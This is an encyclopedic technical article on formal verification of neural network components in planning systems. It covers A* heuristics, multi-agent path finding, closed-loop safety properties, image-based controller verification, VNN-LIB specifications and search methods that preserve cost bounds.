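# Formal verification of learned components in planning systems

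## Planning systems, the parts of them that are learned, and the kinds of guarantee

Formal verification of learned components in planning systems uses mathematical proof to establish what a planner will do when part of it is a neural network. A planner is a program that works out how to get from the current situation to a desired one. It might plan a warehouse robot's route to a shelf, a car's path through a junction, or the motion of a robot arm reaching into a bin. Engineers once wrote every rule in a planner by hand. They now fit some of the rules to data, usually as neural networks, because a network can be faster than a hand-written rule or cope better with crowded and partly hidden surroundings. A learned component is any part of a planner whose behaviour comes from data. Nobody can tell from a network's weights alone how it will behave on an input it has never met, so the usual arguments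 for trusting a planner do not extend to the network.

### Planning as search

A discrete planning problem has five parts (LaValle, 2020, *Problem Formulation*): a set of states, one for each distinct situation of the world; a finite set of actions for each state; a transition function, which gives the state that results from an action; an initial state; and a set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. The problem forms a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. If each edge has a weight, such as distance or time, one can look for the plan with the lowest total weight.

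The standard method for finding a cheapest path from a start state to a goal is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. For each state n, g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of a full path through n. An open list holds the states that the search has reached but not yet explored. At each step, A* removes the state with the lowest f from the list. If that state is a goal, the search stops. Otherwise, A* generates its successors, calculates their g and f, and adds them to the list. If this reveals a cheaper path to a state already seen, the new g replaces the old one.

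A small graph from the 1968 paper, with a goal added, illustrates the steps. Roads run from the start to P (cost 3) and to Q (cost 7), from P to Q (3) and to R (2), from Q to the goal (1), and from R to the goal (4). The cheapest route goes through P and Q and costs 7. Suppose h is exact, with values of 4 at P, 1 at Q, and 4 at R. A* explores P first because f is 3 + 4 = 7 at P and 7 + 1 = 8 at Q. From P it finds the cheaper way to Q, so g(Q) drops to 6 and f(Q) to 7, while f(R) is 5 + 4 = 9. It then explores Q and reaches the goal at cost 7. Now suppose only h(Q) is wrong, at 5 instead of 1. After exploring P, the search has f(Q) = 11 and f(R) = 9, so it goes through R, takes the goal off the list at cost 9, and stops with a plan that costs 2 more than the cheapest one.

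A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the true remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a least-cost path. Until the search ends, some state on a least-cost path is on the open list with its correct g. Its f cannot exceed the cost of that path, because h does not overestimate. A goal reached by a higher-cost path has a higher f, so A* would take the state on the least-cost path off the list first. Their example of an admissible heuristic for road travel is the airline distance, since no road between two cities is shorter.

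### Several robots on one grid

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the standard model for planning paths for several robots without conflicts between them. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out a common vocabulary for it. Each agent has a start and a target vertex on a graph, and in every time step it either waits or moves to an adjacent vertex. A vertex conflict occurs when two agents occupy the same vertex in the same time step. A swapping conflict occurs when two agents exchange places in one time step.

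A two-robot example in *Routing and Scheduling in Answer Set Programming applied to Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) shows both, with a small addition. The grid has two rows, A and B, of four cells each. A blue robot goes from A3 to B4 and a red robot from B1 to A1. They take roundabout routes through A2 and B2 in opposite directions. The addition is that the red robot may wait before it sets off.

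| Time | Blue | Red, no wait | Red, one wait | Red, two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A3 | B1 | B1 | B1 |
| 1 | A2 | B2 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | A2 | B2 | B1 |
| 3 | B3 | A1 | A2 | B2 |
| 4 | B4 | A1 | A1 | A2 |
| 5 | B4 | A1 | A1 | A1 |

If the red robot does not wait, the two robots swap cells between times 1 and 2, a collision that checking only for shared cells would miss. If it waits once, both robots are in B2 at time 2. If it waits twice, neither conflict occurs, but the red robot enters B2 immediately after the blue one leaves. Some authors also forbid this, calling it a following conflict, and the red robot must then wait a third time.

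The meaning of "collision-free" is therefore clear only once the forbidden conflicts are listed, and papers name these conflicts differently. *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search* (2020) uses "edge conflict" for a swap, whereas Stern and colleagues use it only for two agents crossing an edge in the same direction. The classical model also assumes that robots have no volume and that every action takes exactly one time step. A real robot that is wide or late can hit another even when both follow a valid plan, so some planners include enough slack for each agent to run up to k steps behind.

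Most large-scale work in multi-agent path finding (MAPF) still uses conventional search. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 papers in *Where Paths Collide* and found that classical planners had been run on instances with over 1,000 agents, while most experiments with learned planners used between 10 and 100. The case for learning rests on settings where each robot sees only part of the map or where conditions keep changing. Hybrid planners put a learned heuristic or policy inside a classical solver in the hope of keeping the solver's guarantees.

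### Where a network enters a planner

Whether a planning system keeps its guarantees depends on where the network sits. The effect is mildest when the network supplies the heuristic. As the P, Q, R graph showed, an overestimate can raise the plan's cost, while an underestimate only makes the search longer. The path still consists of edges in the graph, so a bad estimate cannot create a collision that the graph does not already allow. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, points out that networks such as DeepCubeA, which solves the Rubik's Cube, regularly overestimate because their training loss penalises errors in both directions equally. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, designed a loss to prevent overestimation, but their network still overestimated about one state in a million. They also proved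 that if A* may reopen states, the extra cost is at most the largest overestimate along a lowest-cost path. In the P, Q, R graph, that limit is 4 and the actual extra cost was 2.

A network can also decide the order in which a search proceeds. Conflict-based search, a leading MAPF method, plans each robot's path alone and then looks for conflicts. If both robots are in B2 at time 2, for example, it splits the problem into two branches, one that bars the blue robot from B2 at that time and one that bars the red robot. Any conflict-free plan survives in at least one branch. There may be many conflicts to choose from, and *Learning to Resolve Conflicts* uses learning to handle them. A poor choice of which conflict to split first loses no solutions as long as the search keeps both branches, but it wastes time, and the search fails if it misses a robot's deadline.

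Errors in a learned action policy affect the robot much more directly than errors in a component backed by search. A policy is a function from the current state, or what the robot observes of it, to the next action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network outputs a probability for each action and the robot takes the most probable one. No search checks that choice, so if the output is "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead, the robot drives into the obstacle. Errors also accumulate, because each action determines the network's next input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every single step and still violate safety over a long run.

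A trajectory generator outputs a whole path at once. *Flow Motion Policy* (2026) describes one for robot arms that generates several candidate paths and executes the first that is free of collisions. A bad candidate wastes a little time, and if every candidate is bad, the arm has no plan. The same network can also run without the collision check, but then the arm executes the path even if it leads to a collision. Omitting the check is tempting because, according to the paper, collision checking takes up to 90% of the computation in conventional motion planning.

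Planners for robot arms and vehicles often draw random configurations and connect those that are free of obstacles. A learned sampler concentrates the draws where solutions are likely. Task and motion planning, which combines a symbolic plan with the geometry needed to carry it out, uses samplers to fill in details such as a grasp. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) trains networks for this kind of job. If the planner still checks every connection, a bad sampler causes no collisions, but it may never draw from a narrow gap that the only solution passes through.

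Perception comes before all of this. The planner works from a map that a network builds from camera images or laser scans. If the network misses a pallet, even a correct search can return a path through it, and the planner's collision checks won't catch the error because they use the same map. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors in segmentation, depth estimation or sensor fusion carry over into a navigation policy. Networks that predict where pedestrians will walk create the same problem.

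### What a guarantee can promise

Safety is the requirement that something bad never happens, and progress is the requirement that something good eventually happens. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, but must at some point visit the break room. Neither requirement implies the other. A robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe but makes no progress, so a proof of safety alone doesn't show that a robot is useful. Roboticists use the term "freezing robot problem" for a similar failure, in which a robot stops among pedestrians because every move looks too risky.

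Completeness is a property of the planning program, not of the motion that follows. A complete planner finds a solution whenever one exists. *Notions of completeness* (LaValle, 2020) also requires the program to report correctly, in finite time, when there is no solution. Sampling-based planners cannot meet this standard, but they can meet weaker ones. A resolution-complete planner samples on a deterministic pattern that comes arbitrarily close to every configuration. It finds a solution in finite time if one exists, but may run forever if none does. For a probabilistically complete planner, the probability of finding an existing solution approaches one as the number of samples grows. This gives little assurance that the planner will find a solution within a given time, because the rate of convergence is usually very hard to establish, as LaValle notes.

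A learned component can remove even the weaker guarantees. If a learned sampler gives some region zero probability, the argument from dense sampling no longer holds. *PoliMop* (2026), a planner that runs learned policies in a simulator while it searches, has no completeness result. It tries several random commands and durations and keeps the best, and it is an open question whether this is probabilistically complete. A closely related method that always applies the best input for a fixed time is not probabilistically complete.

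A solution is optimal if no other solution has a lower cost under a stated measure. The two common measures in MAPF are the sum of costs, which adds up the robots' arrival times, and the makespan, which is the latest arrival time. These measures can rank solutions differently. In the grid example, if the red robot waits twice, the robots arrive at times 4 and 5, so the sum is 9 and the makespan is 5. If the blue robot waits twice instead, they arrive at times 6 and 3, so the sum is still 9 but the makespan is 6.

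A bounded-suboptimal planner returns a solution that costs at most w times the optimum, for a w fixed in advance. If w is 1.5 and the optimal cost is 7, the planner may return a solution that costs 10.5 but not one that costs 11. *EECBS* (2020) is a MAPF search of this type. For a single path, weighted A* multiplies an admissible heuristic, one that never overestimates, by w, which speeds up the search but loosens the bound. DeepCubeA also uses weighted A*, but its heuristic overestimates even before weighting, so w does not bound the cost of its solutions.

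### Proofs, statistics and tests

Each of these guarantees comes in two strengths. A worst-case guarantee covers every state or input in a stated set. A statistical guarantee bounds how often failures occur when inputs come from a stated distribution, and it no longer holds if the inputs in deployment come from a different one.

Sahay's work on heuristics shows how easily a worst-case guarantee can be confused with statistical evidence. Subtracting a constant from a network's output makes it admissible if the constant is at least as large as the network's greatest overestimate over all states. This is a worst-case theorem, but nobody can compute the greatest overestimate for a large puzzle. Sahay therefore took the constant from a validation set of scrambled puzzles and observed no violations in later tests. This is only statistical evidence, and it is weakened by how the overestimates were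 measured. The true distance of a scrambled puzzle from its solution is unknown, so Sahay used the number of scrambling moves instead, which can be too high because some moves may cancel, but never too low. For example, if a puzzle scrambled with 10 moves can be solved in 6 and the network estimates 9, the estimate is 3 too high, but comparing it with 10 shows no overestimate and adds nothing to the constant. Sahay calls this substitution conservative, but it can make the constant too small to ensure admissibility.

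Testing can refute a worst-case claim with a single failure, such as a collision, but can establish one only by covering every case. This is occasionally feasible. The corner pieces of a Rubik's Cube have about 88 million arrangements, and a computer can compare a learned heuristic with the correct value for each one. But the whole cube has roughly 4.33 × 10^19 states, which would take more than 1,300 years to check at a billion per second, and the readings of a laser scanner can combine in far more ways than that. Test runs without failures support a statistical claim about how rare failures are, but they don't show that none exist.

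Settling that question requires a verifier, a program that takes a network or a whole system together with a property and tries to find a proof or a counterexample. A sound verifier reports a property as proved only when the property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly more loosely, as returning "true" for every property that is true. It points out that a program that only searches for counterexamples, and returns "true" when it finds none, is complete by this definition, because a true property has no counterexamples. The program is also unsound, because the search may have missed one. A test campaign that declares a system safe because it found no failures is a verifier of this kind.

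The completeness of a verifier is unrelated to the completeness of a planner. A complete verifier might prove that a planner is incomplete. An incomplete verifier can still prove a policy safe, but it is not guaranteed to give an answer. Many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every real output and possibly some that cannot occur. If every output in the set is safe, the network is safe. If some are unsafe, the danger may be real or may only reflect loose bounds. *FAME* (2026) describes the resulting "don't know" state, in which a property is true but the verifier cannot prove it.

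Users can tolerate an "unknown" much more easily than a false proof, and the field's annual competition scores its entrants accordingly. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), entrants received 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout or an "unknown", and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer.

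## Stating the safety property and choosing what must satisfy it

Before a program can check that "the robot never collides", someone must express that sentence as sets of numbers and a rule that connects them. For example, a small wheeled robot might have three distance sensors, pointing forward, left and right. Its policy is a network that receives the three readings and the direction of the goal, then scores three actions: forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

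### One decision or a whole run

An open-loop property concerns a single evaluation of the network. It consists of an input region X and a set of forbidden outputs Y, and it holds if no input in X produces an output in Y. For the robot, X could contain every input with a front reading of at most 1 metre, and Y every output in which forward has the highest score. The property then means that the robot never chooses to go forward when something is within a metre of its front. Marzari and colleagues, whose example is a similar robot, call such checks step-wise. They use a narrower X, a small box around one typical set of readings that is wide enough to cover sensor noise.

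A closed-loop property concerns the network and its surroundings together, so it needs more ingredients. The start set might contain every position between 1 and 3 metres from a long wall, with the robot facing the wall to within 10 degrees. The dynamics state what an action does: the robot turns 15 degrees left or right, or not at all, and then rolls 0.2 metres in its new direction. They also include a rule that gives the sensor readings at each position. The unsafe set contains every position at or beyond the wall, and the time horizon is 50 steps. If s₀ is the starting state and sₜ the state after t steps, the property is:

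for every s₀ in the start set and every t from 0 to 50, sₜ is not in the unsafe set.

A network can satisfy the open-loop property and still crash the robot. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the wall and heading straight for it, with the goal far away on the other side. Whenever the front reading is 1 metre or less, the network outputs a right turn if the goal is more than 10 degrees to the right, and a left turn otherwise. It never outputs forward in this region, so the open-loop property holds for every input. The robot first turns left, which puts the goal about 15 degrees to its right, so it turns back, and the pattern repeats. Because the robot keeps rolling forward as it turns, its distance to the wall drops from 1.00 metres to 0.81, 0.61, 0.41, 0.21 and 0.02, and the sixth step takes it into the wall.

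An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used 45 small networks to choose an advisory every second: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. A well-known open-loop property requires a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters instead. Its start set has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, and its unsafe set has them less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis found collisions even though it assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

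Small choices in a closed-loop statement can matter a great deal. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft flying head-on, each at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second, could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. The collisions they found are still valid, but a safety proof that used the same checks could miss others. They point out that enlarging the initial set can cover the time between checks.

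The time horizon needs the same care. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of closed-loop verifiers, and one of its 12 tasks is a neural cruise control. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start. This is stricter than "no collision", since a car that violates it may still be far from the one in front. But the property covers only those 5 seconds. According to the benchmark's equations, the front car is still moving at about 23 metres per second when they end, so a proof does not show what happens if it brakes to a halt.

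Most tools check single decisions. Only three of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare are multi-step, their term for reasoning about whole trajectories. A step-wise check, which covers one decision at a time, needs no model of the environment and takes far less computation. Their claim that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks seems too strong, since the comparison run by Sasaki and colleagues is in its eighth year. However, the tasks in that comparison come with known equations of motion, and no such equations are known for a robot moving among pedestrians.

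A stronger open-loop property, such as one that forbids reversing a turn too soon, might have kept the robot from hitting the wall. But showing that this property prevents the collision would again require reasoning about the robot's dynamics.

### Deciding what needs a proof

A designer can sometimes avoid proving anything about the network by putting conventional code between it and the robot's wheels. The code calculates where each proposed step would take the robot, and if that position is at or beyond the wall, it keeps the robot where it is. The robot starts at a positive distance from the wall, and each step either leaves that distance unchanged or replaces it with another positive distance, so it never reaches zero. This proof holds for any network, including one with random weights. It assumes that the robot can stop instantly, that the code uses the true distance to the wall, and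 that every command to the wheels passes through the code.

With this check, the robot from the example stops after five steps, 2 centimetres from the wall. The network then keeps receiving the same inputs and proposing the same turn, which the code blocks each time. The robot is safe, but it will never reach its goal. A proof of progress would still have to cover the network, or the code would need a way to get the robot moving again.

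If nothing checks a network's output, the proof of safety has to cover the network itself. The table shows how this applies to the roles a network can have in a planner. A shield is conventional code that replaces a network's unsafe choices while the system runs.

| Role of the network | Conventional code around it | What needs a proof | What a bad network can still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | A search that follows only edges of the graph | The search code and the graph; for a cost bound, also a limit on overestimates | Expensive plans, long searches |
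| Order of the search | A search that keeps every branch | The search code | Long searches, missed deadlines |
| Sampler | A collision check on every connection | The check; for completeness, also that the samples reach every region | No plan |
| Trajectory generator with a check | A collision check on every candidate | The check, and a safe fallback if it rejects every candidate | No plan |
| Policy with a shield | Code that replaces unsafe actions | The shield, its model of the robot, and that a safe action always remains | No progress |
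| Policy or trajectory generator alone | None | A closed-loop property of the network and the dynamics | Collisions |
| Perception | Usually none that can detect the network's errors | The network, together with a model of the images it receives | Collisions, even with a correct planner |

Where a check is possible, it is usually the option that takes less work, because its proof still holds whenever the network is retrained. This advantage shrinks if the check is itself learned. Some designers train a second network to judge which states are safe, but as Marzari and colleagues point out, that network must then be verified instead.

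### Images that no formula describes

The last row of the table, where the input is a camera image, is the hardest to specify. "The front reading is at most 1 metre" is an inequality on one input, but "there is a pedestrian ahead" is a statement about the world, and nobody has a formula for the arrays of pixels that show one. Listing those arrays is infeasible, because even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^308 possible values, nearly all of which look like noise.

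Researchers often fall back on proving robustness, which means that the network's answer stays nearly the same under any slight change to the pixels of a given photograph. This leaves out most of what changes in a real scene. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives lighting and skid marks on a runway as examples. Robustness also does not show that the answer for the original photograph was right.

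Katz and colleagues proposed a way around the problem and tried it on an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ, from a camera on the wing. A simple formula, −0.74p − 0.44θ, turns the estimates into a steering angle. To describe the possible images, they trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes the true p and θ and two numbers that capture differences between images taken from the same position, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Its output image goes into the controller. The joined network has 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels, so a range of positions can again be written as an interval.

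The rest of the proof is closed-loop. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angles the controller could choose for any image the generator could produce there. They then used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft might reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a fairly small heading error. If it starts on the runway and within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The result was inconclusive for some cells at the runway's edge where the aircraft points outwards.

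These results hold for generated images. They carry over to the aircraft if, for every position, the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver there. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that the controller's steering angle for each real image lies within the range the verifier computed for that cell. Proving either condition requires a description of the real images, which the generator was meant to replace.

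Katz and colleagues instead measured the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce. Most distances were small, but this is evidence only about a sample from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. Closeness in pixels also does not guarantee a similar steering angle. After their first verification results, they narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because the generator often produced flawed images at the edges of the range. They report that this had little effect on the distances, but the change shows how much the theorem depends on choices about the generator.

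In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out that the earlier work also simplified the problem in other ways. It reduced the original images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and it replaced the original generator with a smaller network to make the analysis easier.

A newer kind of generator makes the assumption easier to inspect. In the taxiing work, the two extra inputs have no physical meaning, so we can't tell which weather or light a proof over their whole range covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained generators whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated interval. Their proofs let each quantity take any value in its interval at every step. Real light changes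 more slowly, so the proofs are conservative.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The start set consists of 10,000 cells, each a small range of distances and speeds. With an older generator for grey images, the method of Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues left none undecided after 1,043 GPU-hours. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. With their own generator for colour images, they had decided over 80% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours, but they first had to replace the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify.

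The colour generator from Akinwande and colleagues is also more faithful, scoring 0.823 against simulated camera frames on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.489 for the older generator. But they state that no formal guarantee connects their generators to a real camera. Braking for one stationary obstacle also involves a much simpler scene than driving on a street. A generator for pedestrians would need inputs for their clothing, their posture and whatever partly hides them, and the proof would cover only the variations its designers included.

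### Writing the property down for a verifier

Verifiers read open-loop properties in a common language, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file, called a query, accompanies the network, which is stored separately in a standard format called ONNX. In version 2.0 of the language, the robot's property looks like this, apart from a line for the version number:

```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input  X real [1,4])
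  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

; X[0,0] is the front reading, in metres
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
; bounds on the other three inputs go here

; Y[0,0] is the score for "forward"
(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,2]))
```

The query describes the failure, in which an obstacle is within a metre and forward scores at least as high as left and right. The verifier checks whether any input makes all these assertions true at once. The property holds if the verifier proves that no such input exists.

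The writer therefore has to negate the requirement by hand, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. This is easy to get wrong. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their robot example they write it as "left or right scores higher than forward", which is the safe case. A verifier given this definition would report a violation whenever the robot turned away from the obstacle, and would pass a network that always drove straight into it.

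Mistakes in units can also make the property wrong. One controller in the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues needs 10 subtracted from its output to give the command, so a limit meant for the command would be off by 10 if applied to the raw output. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, built a compiler that automates part of this work. The user writes the requirement in a richer language, which supports "for all" and conversions between variables, and the compiler produces the queries.

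Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects. It also allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its grammar, its rules for number types and the exact mathematical meaning of a query. A query can now refer to several networks, several copies of one network, and values inside a network.

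For generator-based proofs under version 1.0, engineers had to merge the generator and the controller into a single file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 lets them declare the two networks separately and assert that each pixel from the generator equals the matching input of the controller.

The word "real" in the robot's query is also new. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. In version 2.0, the author must either name the network's rounded number type or write "real", which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding.

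VNN-LIB still has no built-in way to represent time. Stating the robot's closed-loop property would require a copy of the network for each of the 50 steps and further assertions to link each action to the next set of readings. These assertions can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the taxiing aircraft's motion involves sines and tangents. Tools for closed-loop properties therefore take the dynamics as a separate input.

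Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 verification competition came with a version 2.0 specification. The tools could handle most of these specifications, and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not recognise. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

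## Keeping completeness and cost bounds when a network guides the search

A search can keep its completeness and cost guarantees no matter which network guides it, but this depends on seemingly minor details of the search code, such as whether the search may discard states or return to ones it has already explored.

### How far an overestimate can mislead A*

Suppose two roads lead from a start S to a goal. The road through A costs 4 and then 6, a total of 10. The road through B costs 5 and then 8, a total of 13. A network supplies the heuristic h, which is correct at B (8) but too high at A (10 instead of 6). After exploring S, A* has f(A) = 4 + 10 = 14 and f(B) = 5 + 8 = 13, so it explores B and puts the goal on the open list with f = 13. Because 13 is lower than 14, A* then takes the goal off the list and returns the road that costs 13 without exploring A.

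The network overestimated by 4, and the plan cost 3 more than necessary. Futuhi and Sturtevant proved that this excess is at most the largest overestimate along an optimal path. Their theorem requires a heuristic that is never negative, is zero at the goal, and is finite wherever a path leads to the goal. A* must also reopen states by putting an explored state back on the open list whenever it finds a cheaper path to it.

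To prove it, let C* be the cost of an optimal path and e the largest overestimate on that path. At any moment before A* takes a goal off the list, follow the optimal path from the start to the first state n that A* has not yet explored with its lowest possible g. Such a state exists, because A* has not yet explored the goal. If n is the start, it is on the open list with g = 0. Otherwise, A* has explored the state before n at its lowest g, and in doing so found the cheapest way to n. So n has its lowest g too, and it must be on the open list, because A* has not explored it at that value. Reopening ensures this even if A* explored n earlier by a more expensive route. Let g*(n) be the true cost from the start to n and h*(n) the true cost from n to the goal, which together make C*. Then:

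f(n) = g*(n) + h(n) ≤ g*(n) + h*(n) + e = C* + e.

When A* takes a goal with cost C off the list, the goal's f is also C, because h is zero there. No state on the list has a lower f, so C ≤ f(n) ≤ C* + e.

Futuhi and Sturtevant's published induction has a small gap. They assume that A* moves the next state on the path back to the open list whenever it has already explored that state, but A* does this only if the new route has a lower cost. Starting from the first unfinished state, as above, avoids the problem.

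In the example, any overestimate below 3 at A would be harmless, because it would keep the bound below 13 and no road costs more than 10 but less than 13. The proof also shows that A* finds a plan whenever one exists. The open list cannot be empty while n is on it, and in a finite graph A* can reopen a state only finitely many times, since g must fall each time. But this requires h to be finite. If the search discards states that the network labels dead ends, one false label may remove the only path to the goal.

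Many implementations skip reopening to save time. In *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014) ran weighted A* with a weight of 10 on 35,360 path-finding problems and found that, with reopening, 91% of its explorations were repeats. Skipping reopening cut the work from 3.28 times that of plain A* to 0.30 times, but the average plan went from 12% above the optimum to 18%.

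In the worst case, the errors along the path add up if the search does not reopen states, whereas only the largest error counts if it does. The error on an edge is its inconsistency, the amount by which the drop in h along the edge exceeds the edge's cost. Valenzano and colleagues proved that, without reopening, the extra cost is at most the sum of these errors over an optimal path, leaving out the first edge. They also built graphs that come arbitrarily close to this limit. In one, the heuristic is admissible and the optimal path costs 6, but a search without reopening returns a plan that costs almost 12 because it first reaches and explores a state by a costlier path, then ignores the cheaper one. In larger graphs of this kind, the returned plan can cost nearly 2,550 when the optimal path costs 100. A network's estimates for neighbouring states can easily differ by more than the cost of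 the edge between them, so a search with a learned heuristic needs reopening even if the heuristic never overestimates.

### Capping the network's estimate

The theorem is useful only to someone who knows e, but a cap on the network's output provides a value for it. Let a(s) be a conventional admissible heuristic, such as the straight-line distance, and N(s) the network's output, with negative values replaced by zero. The search then uses

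h(s) = min(N(s), w · a(s)).

Since a never overestimates, h(s) is at most w · h*(s), so the overestimate is at most (w − 1) · h*(s). On an optimal path, h*(s) is at most C*, which makes e at most (w − 1) · C*. At the goal, a is zero, so h is zero too. The theorem now gives

C ≤ C* + (w − 1) · C* = w · C*.

This holds for any network. With w = 1.2, the plan in the example can cost at most 12, so A* must return the road that costs 10. If a(A) is 5, the cap reduces the network's output from 10 to 6. The cap also makes infinite outputs finite, so they cannot falsely mark a state as a dead end. The code must still catch outputs that are not numbers, because comparisons with them can behave unpredictably.

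Because the cap scales with the conventional heuristic's estimate a(s), the network has no influence where a(s) is zero and can correct only part of the error where a(s) is far too low. An additive cap, a(s) + e, lets h exceed a(s) by up to e regardless of the size of a(s). It guarantees a solution cost of at most C* + e, provided the code sets h to zero at the goal.

Weighted A* is the special case in which the network's output always exceeds the cap. A capped network can therefore be seen as setting how much of the permitted inflation to use in each state. Most researchers believe that Weighted A*'s plans often cost much less than w times the optimum, although *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) notes that published data on this is scarce. Weighted A* keeps its factor w without reopening states if a is consistent, meaning that a never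 falls by more than an edge's cost along that edge. An implementation that uses the capped heuristic does need reopening to keep the factor, because the network can make the heuristic jump between neighbours.

Weighting the network's own estimate by w, as DeepCubeA does, gives a weaker guarantee. If the network overestimates by at most a factor r, the plan costs at most w · r times the optimum. If r is unknown, there is no bound.

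*A-MHA* (2025) runs an anchor search, which uses an admissible heuristic weighted by w₁, alongside separate searches that can use any heuristics, including unreliable ones. The separate searches may explore a state only if its priority is at most w₂ times the lowest priority in the anchor search. The solution costs at most w₁ · w₂ times the optimum, and each round explores a state at most twice.

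### Focal search

Focal search, which Pearl and Kim introduced in 1982, gives a network more freedom than a cap does. The open list uses only the admissible heuristic a, so f(s) = g(s) + a(s). The network chooses from part of that list:

1. Find the lowest f on the open list, f_min.
2. Collect every state on the open list whose f is at most w · f_min. These states form the focal list.
3. Let the network pick any state from the focal list.
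4. If that state is a goal, return its path. Otherwise explore it, update the open list, and go back to step 1.

With w = 1.2 and f_min = 100, the limit is 120. If the open list holds states with f-values of 100, 108, 119 and 123, the network may pick any except the last. If it picks the state with 119 and that state is a goal, the plan costs 119, while the optimal cost C* is at least 100. This is because the unfinished state n from the earlier proof is on the open list, and its f-value is at most C* because a is admissible, so f_min is also at most C*. A goal from the focal list therefore costs at most w · f_min, which is at most w · C*. If further exploration raises f_min to 105, the limit rises to 126 and the state with 123 becomes eligible.

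The proof does not depend on how the network ranks the states, so the network's output need not be an estimate of cost. The network also cannot prevent the search from finishing, because the focal list always contains the state with f_min, and in a finite graph the search can explore states only a finite number of times.

*Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) used this freedom to put a learned policy inside a search with a cost bound. Following the policy without search is risky even if it is accurate. A policy that picks an optimal move 95% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of completing an optimal 50-move solution. The paper compared several ways of ranking the focal list. One multiplies the policy's probabilities along the path to a state. Another counts discrepancies, the moves on the path that differ from the policy's first choice,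 and prefers the state with the fewest.

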